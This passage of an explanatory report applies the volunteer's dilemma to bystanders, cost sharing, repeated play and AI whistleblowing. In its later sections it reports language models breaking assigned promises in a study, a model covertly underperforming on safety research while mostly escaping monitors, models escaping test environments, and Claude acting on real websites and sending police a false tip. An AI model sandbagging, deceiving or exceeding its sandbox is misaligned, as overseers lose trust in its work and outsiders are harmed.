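He considers two other explanations for why groups did so much better. The first is that some people are eager to help. Such people should help immediately whatever the group size, but none of the 56 bystanders always did, whereas a sizeable minority went first in the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues. The second is that people in larger groups help early by mistake. But a lone bystander has no good reason to do anything except help immediately or not at all, and 86% of lone bystanders chose one of those.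 Most of the rest helped within the first two seconds, so mistakes were probably too rare to explain the groups' results.

The selfish minority explains these results well, but it can't explain why groups of a hundred did so well in the one-shot experiments. Suppose that 30% of people never volunteer in a one-shot game with a cost ratio of 0.25. A lone person then fails to act 30% of the time and a pair 9% of the time. In a group of three, the willing members can make up for the unwilling ones, but they do so only until the failure probability returns to its original equilibrium value of 12.5%. As the group grows further, the probability rises towards 25%, as before. Selfish people make it risky to depend on one or two bystanders, but they don't stop the willing members of a large crowd from relying on one another. To explain the success of the large groups, some people must volunteer more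 than the equilibrium requires, or find volunteering much less burdensome than others do.

Campos-Mercade also concludes that victims should prefer a small group of bystanders if almost everyone is willing to help, and a larger one if enough people are selfish. For simplicity, his extended model assumes that bystanders know how many of the others in their group are selfish, although his subjects could not have known this. He notes that the models of Bliss and Nalebuff and of Weesie give similar results without this assumption.

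### Caring, and expecting others to care

The Copenhagen experiment somewhat supports the assumption that bystanders care about the victim's welfare. Each second of delay would have taken a point from the victim, and most people who were alone helped at once. In groups, people who wanted the satisfaction of helping for its own sake should have hurried to be first, but hardly anyone consistently did.

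Some bystanders in groups planned to help after 16 to 19 seconds. By then, they would have given up 4 points to save the victim 1 to 4 points. Someone who valued the victim's points as much as their own would never gain by this and would usually lose. Campos-Mercade suggests that these subjects did not want to see themselves as people who would never help, so they volunteered very late and hoped somebody else would go first. In most cases, somebody did. They had probably understood the game, because when alone they had all either helped immediately or not at all.

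These late volunteers were waiting strategically, though their motive may have been their own conscience. The volunteer's dilemma can still describe them if their discomfort disappears when another person helps. The model therefore requires slightly less than concern for the victim. Each bystander must only be nearly as satisfied by another person's help as by their own.

The model also requires bystanders to guess correctly that others care. Campos-Mercade did not ask his subjects what they expected, but they waited longer with three other bystanders than with one, as the model predicts if they thought any of the others might help. The single-sex sessions run by Babcock and colleagues are more direct evidence that people act on such expectations, although their subjects stood to gain money themselves. Hillenbrand and colleagues' study of online workers is contrary evidence, since those most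 confident in their teammates volunteered most.

These guesses were also easier to make in the laboratory than they would be on a street. Every bystander knew that the others had read the same instructions and could help by pressing the same button. Each subject also faced all three group sizes within a few minutes, in random order, which may have drawn attention to the number of other helpers. Choosing a number of seconds in advance also encouraged subjects to think about waiting. The stakes were tiny. Helping cost one Danish krone, about 14 euro cents, and the victim could lose at most five kroner in a round.

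### What the experiment could not measure

Campos-Mercade designed his experiment to exclude two of the psychologists' explanations. The bystanders knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so they had no reason to take other people's inaction as a sign that nothing was wrong. They also could not embarrass themselves by responding to a false alarm, and their choices were anonymous. This makes it easier to attribute the delay to strategic waiting, but it also means that the experiment cannot show how much pluralistic ignorance or evaluation apprehension contributes to inaction elsewhere, or whether either matters more than strategic waiting. He presents strategic waiting as adding to those explanations, not replacing them.

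In a real emergency, the mechanisms could also reinforce one another. Suppose five people hear a cry from a neighbouring building, and each is willing to go and look but waits half a minute in case someone else does. Each then sees four people doing nothing. If they are unsure what they heard, they may take this as evidence that there is no emergency, when the others were only waiting for someone else to go.

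## Sharing the cost, talking and repeating the game

The five people who hear the cry could also go and look together, or ask one another who is going. If they live in the same building, they may already have a habit they can follow. The standard game excludes these possibilities because every volunteer bears the full cost, the players cannot talk, and they meet only once. Relaxing these rules can make it more likely that somebody acts, though some changes help less than one might expect.

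### Splitting the bill

In *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie and Franzen (1998) analyse a version in which the volunteers divide K equally. One of their examples is a crime in which several bystanders step in, so each is less likely to get hurt. On the dark street, suppose the cost of calling is a £2.50 call-out fee, which the electricity company splits among the households that rang.

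Take a pair, with the power worth £10 to each household, and let q again be the probability that each holds back. A household that calls pays the whole fee if its neighbour holds back and half of it if the neighbour calls too, so it pays K × (1 + q)/2 on average. A household that holds back loses U with probability q. In the symmetric equilibrium these are equal:

0.25 × (1 + q)/2 = q, so q = 1/7

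When callers share the cost, each household calls with probability 6/7, or about 86%, compared with 75% when every caller bears the full cost. The probability that nobody calls drops from about 6% to 1/49, or about 2%.

For a group of n, the condition becomes

K × (1 − q^n)/(n × (1 − q)) = U × q^(n − 1)

where the left-hand side is a caller's average share of the cost. The table compares the two versions at a cost ratio of 0.25.

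| Households | Failure, each caller pays in full | Failure, callers split the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 18.9% | 6.9% |
| 12 | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| Limit as n grows | 25.0% | 9.7% |

Sharing the cost cuts the failure probability by more than half at every group size, but larger groups still fail more often. Even on a big street, a caller's average share never drops below about 39% of the fee, because only households that call split it and the average number of callers never rises above about 2.3. A household can still avoid paying anything by not calling.

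When a job can't be divided, a group can ask for volunteers and pick one of them at random to do it. Bergstrom (2012) shows in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* that failure still becomes more likely as the group grows. Weesie and Franzen explain that this lottery resembles sharing the cost, because a one-in-three chance of paying £2.50 costs the same on average as paying a third of £2.50. The two arrangements give the same predictions for people who care only about averages, but people who dislike risk should volunteer less often when a lottery decides who pays.

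A lottery among the whole group would give a higher average payoff than a lottery among volunteers. In the street of twelve, a household earns £8.98 on average if only the callers share the fee, and £9.79 if all twelve agree in advance to draw lots. Nobody can then avoid the draw by keeping quiet, and somebody always calls. Weesie and Franzen point out that every player would prefer to commit to the group lottery beforehand.

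They tested cost sharing with a questionnaire posted to 850 students in Berne, and analysed the responses of the 465 who returned it and answered the control questions correctly. The benefit was 100 points, which the students expected to be worth 10 Swiss francs, although everyone in fact received 10 francs. The table gives the observed volunteering rates and the failure probabilities they imply.

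| Group size | Cost | Volunteered, full cost | Volunteered, shared cost | Failure, full cost | Failure, shared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 46% | 66% | 29% | 12% |
| 4 | 40 | 24% | 41% | 33% | 12% |
| 8 | 40 | 24% | 22% | 11% | 14% |
| 2 | 80 | 21% | 53% | 62% | 22% |
| 4 | 80 | 18% | 25% | 45% | 32% |
| 8 | 80 | 15% | 29% | 27% | 6% |

Sharing the cost raised the volunteering rate in five of the six comparisons, most of all in pairs. Each rate is based on only about 40 students, so the exception may well be due to chance. As in the other experiments, the predicted rise in failure with group size did not appear. Groups of eight did best in three of the four conditions.

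### When company makes the job cheaper

An equal split leaves the total cost unchanged. In some situations a second volunteer reduces the total as well. An employer can easily punish one employee who reports wrongdoing, but may find it impractical to punish twenty. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, model this by making each volunteer's cost fall exponentially with the number of volunteers. If k people volunteer, each pays

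U × (K/U)^k

A lone caller on the dark street would pay £2.50, while two callers would pay 62.5p each, or £1.25 together. A second call would halve the total cost, so it is no longer a waste.

Each person still volunteers less often in a larger group. But if the cost ratio is low enough, the extra people more than make up for this, and the failure probability falls as the group grows. The table shows the failure probability at three cost ratios.

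| Players | K/U = 0.1 | K/U = 0.25 | K/U = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.012% | 0.59% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.009% | 0.80% | 16% |
| 12 | under 0.001% | 0.57% | 23% |
| Limit as n grows | under 0.001% | 0.39% | 25% |

Amir and colleagues prove that only three patterns are possible. Below one cost ratio, about 0.15 by their formula, larger groups always do better. Above a second, about 0.35, larger groups always do worse. Between the two, failure becomes more likely as the group grows, and then less likely.

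The result depends heavily on the formula, chosen partly because it keeps the mathematics tractable. The cost ratio, K/U, sets both the cost of acting alone and how quickly additional volunteers reduce that cost. At a ratio of 0.1, a second volunteer cuts each person's cost by 90%, compared with 50% at a ratio of 0.5. So the model does not show that a low cost is enough to make larger groups succeed more often. A low cost does not have that effect in the standard game, where additional volunteers don't reduce each person's cost.

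### Not knowing how many others there are

People who hear a scream through a wall rarely know how many others heard it. Their decision then depends on what they believe about the size of the group.

Suppose each household thinks it equally likely that it has one neighbour or eleven, and let q be the chance that any given household does not call. At a cost ratio of 0.25, a household is willing to randomise if the average of q and q^11 is 0.25, which gives a volunteering rate of about 50%. If it knew that it had six neighbours, the average number, the rate would be only 21%. An unsure household gives more weight to the possibility of having one neighbour, because its own call is much more likely to matter then. So uncertainty around a given average makes people volunteer more.

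Not knowing the group's size also changes which groups fail. A pair that doesn't know it is a pair fails 25% of the time, compared with 6% if it knew, while a street of twelve almost never fails. If the two sizes really are equally common, the overall failure probability is 12.5%, slightly below the 14% if everyone knew the size of their street.

This improvement disappears if people reason from where most households live. If half of all streets have two households and half have twelve, six out of seven households live on the longer streets. A household that knows only this will expect to have eleven neighbours and will call 16% of the time. Nobody then calls 13% of the time on streets of twelve and 71% of the time on streets of two. Uncertainty about numbers is therefore most dangerous for a victim with few bystanders when most bystanders are used to crowds.

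### Saying who will do it

Talking could remove the problem altogether. As with the people on the pavement, one household can settle who does it by saying "I'll call". Economists describe such statements as cheap talk because they cost nothing and nobody enforces them, but this household then has good reason to keep its word even without enforcement.

The harder problem is getting a household to say "I'll call", because each would rather say "I'm not calling" and be believed. Between two households, a believed refusal also settles the matter, since it leaves the other to call. But on a street of twelve it rules out only one possible caller, and if all twelve refuse, they still haven't settled who will call.

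A selfish household has no reason to offer to call. If it offers, it earns U − K, which is what it would have earned on average if nobody had spoken. If it keeps quiet, another household might offer instead. So the households can end up waiting for one another to speak, much as they would have waited for one another to call. But an offer costs the speaker nothing on average and gives each of the others an average of £2.50, so a household that cares even slightly about its neighbours should make one.

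A promise to call is self-enforcing in this game only when one household makes it. If two households promise, each can save K by relying on the other, and if both do so, nobody calls.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models handle such promises. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three. A model that volunteered got $0. One that held back got $1 if another model volunteered and lost $5 if none did. In this report's notation, U is 6 and K is 1.

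The researchers chose each model's announcement. They told the model what it had publicly announced and how many of the other players had announced the same or the opposite, instructed it to maximise its payout, and asked what it would actually do. Any departure from the announcement counted as a lie, including volunteering after announcing "no". The table gives the action with the highest payout if the other players do what they announced.

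| The model announced | The others announced | Best-paying action |
|---|---|---|
| It will volunteer | At least one will volunteer | Break its word and save the cost |
| It will volunteer | None will volunteer | Keep its word |
| It will not volunteer | At least one will volunteer | Keep its word |
| It will not volunteer | None will volunteer | Break its word and prevent the loss |

The test covered every combination of announcements, and in exactly half of them lying gives the higher payoff, whatever the group size. A model that always chose the action with the highest payoff would therefore lie 50% of the time, as GPT-5-mini did at every group size from three to ten players. Across all nine models, the average lying rate was between 35% and 41%, with no trend by group size. Shi and colleagues' headline figure of 57% is an average over six different games.

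Individual models' lying rates ranged from 0% to 67%, and they are a poor guide to how useful a model would be in a group. Qwen3-235B never lied in groups of three or four, so after announcing "no" it didn't volunteer, even when everyone else had also announced "no" and the group would lose as a result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini each lied 50% of the time in those groups. GPT-5-mini told only profitable lies, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the mix of profitable and harmful lies that a model would tell if it never volunteered, even when it was the only one that had promised to.

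Even a lie that raises a player's payoff is safe only if the other players don't tell it too. GPT-5-mini didn't volunteer when all three players had promised to, because it could leave the job to the other two. If three copies of it had been in that position together, usually none would have volunteered. Shi and colleagues tested one model at a time, so they did not observe this. They expect a model willing to break an assigned promise to break one of its own too, but a model that could choose its words might not make a redundant promise in the first place.

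### Taking turns

Neighbours who face many power cuts together can take turns calling. Each household then calls once in every n power cuts and earns U − K/n on average, as it would with a fair lottery, and the power always comes back. A household would lose by skipping its turn, because the others are not going to call. The rotation therefore needs no threat of retaliation, unlike cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it is stable even in a power cut that everyone knows will be the last.

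Strangers still have to get the rotation started. In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance that exactly one household calls is

n × (1 − q) × K/U

At a cost ratio of 0.25, the equilibrium chance that exactly one household calls is 37.5% in a pair and 35.5% in a street of twelve. If the households keep playing that equilibrium until exactly one of them calls, they will need fewer than three power cuts on average. In a pair, the other household then takes the next turn, but in a street of twelve, the other eleven still need an order, such as their house numbers.

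A simpler convention is for whoever called last time to call again. Households have less to remember, but each has a reason to avoid being the first to call. Sharing the cost would make a permanent arrangement fairer but less stable. Amir, Liu and colleagues, in *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, find that a single volunteer will keep acting however little the players care about future rounds. An arrangement with two volunteers is the hardest to sustain, since either can drop out and leave the job to the other. Beyond two, cooperation becomes easier to sustain as more people join, and they conclude that having everyone volunteer is the best arrangement overall.

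*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also tested language models in a repeated version with three players. In each game, three copies of one small open-weight model played 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. The study covered seven model families, each at three stages: after pretraining on text, after fine-tuning on example responses, and after further training on preferences or rewards. The table shows how often the models volunteered when they could see forty rounds, beside the one-shot equilibrium rate.

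| Cost ratio | One-shot equilibrium | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on examples | Further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 65% | 81% | 52% | 46% |
| 0.375 | 39% | 77% | 49% | 43% |
| 0.625 | 21% | 75% | 44% | 37% |
| 0.875 | 6% | 70% | 42% | 34% |

The models responded to cost in the right direction, but much less than the equilibrium requires. The further-trained models volunteered least, which Liu and colleagues treat as a decline in cooperation. In this game it could be an improvement, because the volunteering rate doesn't show whether players are taking turns. Three players who took perfect turns would each volunteer 33% of the time and always have a volunteer, while three who each volunteered at random 34% of the time would have none in 29% of rounds.

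Several of the pretrained models volunteered in nearly every round whatever the cost, so nearly every round had three volunteers when one was enough. At a cost ratio of 0.875, players who always volunteer keep only an eighth of the benefit. They would keep about 41% if each volunteered at random 34% of the time, even though some rounds would have no volunteer, and 71% if they took turns.

Seeing a record of forty rounds instead of two had a more negative effect on volunteering in the fine-tuned models than in the pretrained ones, and the most negative effect in those with further training. Averaged over the volunteer's dilemma and five other games, the longer record reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 in the fine-tuned models and 11 in those with further training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may hold back after its partners do, which gives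 the partners a reason to keep holding back. That would be a sensible way to discipline a partner in a prisoner's dilemma, but in the volunteer's dilemma a player who expects the others to hold back should volunteer.

In single decisions, the further-trained models volunteered about 3 percentage points more often than the models fine-tuned only on examples, but in repeated play they volunteered about 7 points less often. One-off tests would have missed this reversal. The difference moved in the same direction in all seven families.

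### Naming one person

The simplest change is to decide in advance who should volunteer. This selects an equilibrium with a single volunteer, so the failure probability no longer depends on group size. Even an informal request helps, as it did when Babcock and colleagues had an outsider ask one member of each group to volunteer.

The named person must be able to notice the problem, and must prefer acting to letting everyone lose. If the job costs that person more than U, naming them changes nothing unless the group also pays them or penalises them for doing nothing. They must also know that the job is theirs. If the other households believe that number 7 is responsible but number 7 doesn't know, nobody calls. The opposite mistake, where number 7 knows and the others don't, is much less serious because it leads to some unnecessary calls rather than none.

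The named household's reliability matters because the others leave the call to it. Suppose it acts 90% of the time. At a cost ratio of 0.25, a 10% risk that it fails to act is too small to make any neighbour call, so the street fails 10% of the time. That is much better than the 22% failure rate for an uncoordinated street of twelve, but worse than the 6% for an uncoordinated pair. In the street of twelve, naming a household lowers the failure rate only if that household acts more than 78% of the time.

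A deputy can act when the named person doesn't, provided the deputy can see whether that person has acted and still has time to step in. If each of them misses one case in ten, independently, the chance that nobody acts falls from 10% to 1%. But a deputy who can't see what the named person has done has to guess, and the two are then in a two-person volunteer's dilemma.

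## Who pays the cost of an AI warning

An employee of an AI company who learns that a model is dangerous may face much the same choice as a household on the dark street. Several colleagues probably know too, and any of them could tell a regulator or the public. Whoever does may lose their job, while everyone else shares the benefit. An AI warning here means a disclosure or public statement that an AI system or project is dangerous, made at a loss to whoever gives it. Companies and governments can give one as well as individuals.

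Nobody appears to have published an analysis of AI warnings as a volunteer's dilemma, so the comparison is an inference. It depends on two of the game's conditions. First, K must be less than U, so that a party would warn if it were sure that nobody else would. Second, the parties must choose without knowing what the others will do. A party whose K exceeds its U keeps quiet even when nobody else knows of the danger, so it isn't silent because it expects someone else to warn. Parties that can watch or talk to one another are playing a version of the game that allows waiting or promises, and groups often do better in those versions.

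### What a warning is worth to the person who gives it

A household that calls the electricity company gets its lights back, whereas a researcher who warns of a catastrophe only somewhat lowers the chance of it. For the researcher, U is therefore the value of avoiding the catastrophe multiplied by how much one warning reduces its probability.

Suppose a researcher thinks AI might kill everyone, values their own survival at $10 million, and would lose $2 million by speaking out. If they care only about themselves, the warning must cut their chance of dying by more than 20 percentage points for K to be below U, and hardly any single warning could do that. If they also count everyone else's life, a warning that lowers the risk by one in a million saves about 8,000 lives on average, and the $2 million looks small by comparison.

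So K/U may be far above 1 for some people and close to 0 for others, and there is little strategic waiting at either extreme. The selfish researcher would never warn. Among convinced altruists, the equilibrium probability that nobody warns can't exceed K/U, so somebody almost certainly would warn. The game is most useful for understanding people in the middle, such as those who care about others but doubt that anyone would listen.

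### Kokotajlo and the right to warn

The best-documented cost is the one Daniel Kokotajlo faced. He worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that the agreement would have barred even criticism based on public facts.

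Kokotajlo refused to sign. He wrote that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say about OpenAI, so he was risking this money to stay free to give a warning.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity. Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May 2024, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The company then told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. TIME accordingly writes that the clause "would have cost him" the money. AIWI quotes a forum user who believed that OpenAI gave the units back, but it doesn't quote Kokotajlo confirming this. In the volunteer's dilemma, what he expected matters more than the outcome, because people decide whether to volunteer based on the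 K they foresee.

His refusal resembles the game in one respect: one person took the risk and hundreds benefited. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements. After he refused, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard contract and released former staff from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

The agreement also banned signers from mentioning that it existed, which kept them ignorant of one another's choices, as the game assumes players are. But someone who doesn't know that others face the same choice can't be waiting for them to act. Many signers may simply have valued their equity more than the freedom to criticise OpenAI.

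In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who disclose risks. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers they feared were legal.

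Current employees appear to have thought signing publicly was riskier than former employees did. Of the 13 signatories, four of the five who still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind withheld their names, compared with two of the eight who had left. Those who gave their names have mostly done well since. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo runs a forecasting organisation. This is weak evidence that giving a warning does little personal harm, though, because people who expected to suffer more had more reason not to sign.

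### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught up in a race. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so leaving then was expensive. He would have given up the same equity by leaving quietly, so the loss was not entirely a cost of the warning.

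One AI warning was apparently not enough, unlike the one phone call on the dark street. Two of Coxon's colleagues also spoke up the same night, while still employed at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that concern was greatest among senior employees.

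When Coxon spoke out, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In a volunteer's dilemma, his warning would have added nothing to that letter. But Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed. A later warning can evidently do something that an earlier one did not. The first speaker may also make it safer for the next, in which case people have less reason to hold back once somebody has spoken.

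This covers only broad warnings about where AI is heading, which thousands of people are in a position to give. A specific danger inside one company fits the volunteer's dilemma better, because few people know of it and one credible report might be enough. Some of those warnings stay inside the company. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that shortly afterwards David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants.

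### How staff judge the risk of dismissal

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The three deny this and claim that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They also fear a "chilling" effect on those who remain (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI says the decision had nothing to do with their raising concerns.

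Neither outsiders nor most colleagues can settle this, but colleagues still have to estimate their own K. If they believe the researchers' account, or merely think it possible, their estimate will rise. Earlier disputes left the same doubt. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says the company told him it had fired him rather than warning him because of a memo he had written about security.

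Giving a warning is riskier for some employees than for others. Hubinger and Marks criticised the industry under their own names while working for one of its largest companies. An index published in January 2026, which AIWI summarises, gave Anthropic full marks for stating that its agreements with staff can't prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7 out of 10 on the same question, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek scored 0. The same discovery could therefore lead to a warning at one company and silence at another, even if an equal number of people knew.

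### An experiment on whistleblowing

Few laboratory experiments have tested whether insiders leave reporting to one another. In *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) had one player propose how to divide a pot of money among the others. Some of the others were insiders, who knew the size of the pot and could pay to reveal it. The rest were outsiders, who did not know its size but could reject an offer that seemed unfair.

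When the pot was small, insiders had a selfish reason to reveal its size, because outsiders might otherwise mistake a fair offer for a stingy one and reject it. When the pot was large, insiders could only reveal its size out of altruism. The experimenters also varied whether one or two insiders could speak up.

Close to 60% of insiders blew the whistle when nobody else could, whatever the size of the pot. About 40% stayed silent even then, so they didn't meet the game's first condition. When a second insider could also report, the share who blew the whistle fell to 20% if altruism was the only motive, but didn't fall if self-interest was also a motive.

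| Reason to report | Insiders | Each reports | Nobody reports (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism only | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Altruism only | 2 | 20% | 64% |
| Self-interest as well | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Self-interest as well | 2 | 60% | 16% |

The last column is based on the assumption that insiders decide independently. It implies that altruistic reporting was less likely with two insiders than with one, a pattern that the group-size experiments mostly did not show.

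Strategic waiting could explain both results if the cost ratio differed between them. Suppose 60% of insiders are willing to report when alone, and all of these willing insiders have the same cost ratio. If insiders in pairs report 20% of the time, each faces an 80% chance that the other stays silent, so willing insiders will randomise only if K/U is 0.8. If the rate stays at 60%, the chance that the other stays silent is 40%, and every willing insider should report as long as K/U is below 0.4. A selfish gain on top of the altruistic one raises U, so a lower ratio is plausible in that case. But the results would also fit people who feel less responsible when someone else could act, but report anyway when their own money is at stake.

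In an earlier version of the study, Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) concluded that whistleblowing policy should make sure insiders see a gain for their own group, and need not worry about free riding among them. That is discouraging for AI warnings, which mostly benefit strangers. But the experiment had at most two insiders, so it can't show whether larger groups would recover, as they did in other experiments.

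### What developers risk by disclosing

A company that publishes its own model's failures may lose customers, attract lawsuits and invite regulation. It also gives competitors information about its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this effect with two AI laboratories. One finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish it, which helps defenders, for example by letting them fix vulnerable software. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up its own research.

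A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more if its warning prompts a rival to speed up, so the most advanced laboratories are the most likely to keep quiet. Because the rival knows this, it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a finding the law required a laboratory to disclose.

In the terms of the volunteer's dilemma, U is what the laboratory gains from reporting, and K is the cost of preparing the report plus the expected loss from the rival's response. Suppose that half of dangerous findings come from advanced laboratories, and that the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the reporting laboratory is advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 units and a less advanced one loses 1. The cost of preparing a report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The table shows what happens in equilibrium when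 a subsidy doubles the gain from reporting.

| Gain from reporting | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings after which the rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% | 50% |

The subsidy doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one sets off a race, so races triggered by warnings become four times as common. Advanced laboratories make up 40% of those giving warnings in both rows. Someone who checked only the number and source of warnings would miss the change in the rival's behaviour.

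Ding also proves that if a laboratory gains from warning only by making a shared accident less likely, the warnings it chooses to give reduce the overall risk of an accident, even allowing for the rival's response. Outside rewards can break this guarantee because they may encourage warnings that do more to speed up the rival than to protect anyone.

In this model, only one laboratory has the evidence, so it can't be waiting for another to publish. The same is true of many real disclosures. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and 16% when it looked like research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed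 this, so outsiders were unlikely to find it. If OpenAI had not published, the likely reason would have been that K exceeded U.

Staying silent may also hurt a company when outsiders can find the problem themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. One model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about unsolved murders. *Fortune* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". A company that expects someone else to expose a failure may be better off disclosing it first, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma, expecting someone else to act is a reason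 to wait.

Waiting for others is more plausible when several companies have the same problem, such as models that break out of their test environments. Each might hope that another will admit to it first and take most of the criticism. The disclosures in 2026 don't look much like this. Huamani notes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced such escapes about a week apart in the summer. Lau and colleagues describe further disclosures by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September. One admission may have made the next less embarrassing, or prompted other companies to check their own records.

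Some critics doubt that warnings cost companies anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's presentation of a model that could find serious software vulnerabilities "fear-based marketing". If warnings of danger help sell a model, K is negative and every company should want to volunteer. This is more plausible when a company claims that its model is dangerously powerful than when it admits that its model secretly does poor work.

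### What governments risk by warning first

AI companies have increasingly asked others to act. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. A government has less to fear than an employee, who can lose a job, or a company, which can lose market share. But a government can still lose investment to more welcoming countries and damage relations with an ally whose companies it criticises.

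The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took some of this risk on 30 November 2026 with a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. But President Trump, who leads Britain's closest ally, had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September and promised not to hinder the industry.

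Burnham limited the cost by asking for a joint commitment. Binding rules on British companies alone would have cost Britain more and done little about models that American and Chinese companies train elsewhere. For such a country, K may well exceed U for strict rules at home but not for a speech. How much a speech achieves depends on how many other governments join in, so a game in which one volunteer is enough fits it poorly.

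Governments also fail the game's second condition more clearly than anyone else. They talk constantly, watch what others announce and can make their promises conditional on other countries' promises. Before Britain spoke, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked countries in September for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. A government that hesitates is therefore more likely to be bargaining, or to doubt the danger, than to be guessing whether somebody else will give the warning.

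### Ten employees who know

The game fits best when a modest number of employees know of a specific danger, can't safely discuss it, and would each report it if they were the only one who knew. With ten such employees and a cost ratio of 0.25, the equilibrium probability that nobody reports is 0.25^(10/9), or about 21%. If a new law halves the cost of reporting, that probability falls to 0.125^(10/9), or about 10%.

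In experiments, large groups nearly always contained a volunteer, so the table includes a second prediction, from the quantal response model. This prediction uses the precision that Goeree, Holt and Smith estimated and the payoff scale of their experiment.

| Cost ratio | Each reports, equilibrium | Nobody reports, equilibrium | Each reports, quantal response | Nobody reports, quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
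| 0.25 | 14% | 21% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.125 | 21% | 10% | 31% | 2% |

The second prediction is more hopeful, but it relies on people volunteering when it isn't in their interest, which they do less readily when a mistake could end their career. Under both predictions, halving the cost reduces the chance of silence by at least half. Halving the number of people who know has much less effect. With five employees and a cost ratio of 0.25, the equilibrium chance of silence is still 18%.

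This analysis assumes that K is below U. If the cost is three times the benefit, all ten stay silent, even after a law halves the cost. If the cost is 1.2 times the benefit, halving it lowers the ratio to 0.6, and the equilibrium chance that all ten stay silent falls from 100% to 57%. The same modest legal protection could therefore make a warning much more likely at one company and have no effect at another.

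Nobody can check these figures against real cases, because a danger that all ten employees keep to themselves leaves no public record. Known warnings show that some people speak up, but not how often everyone stays silent.

### Laws that protect employees

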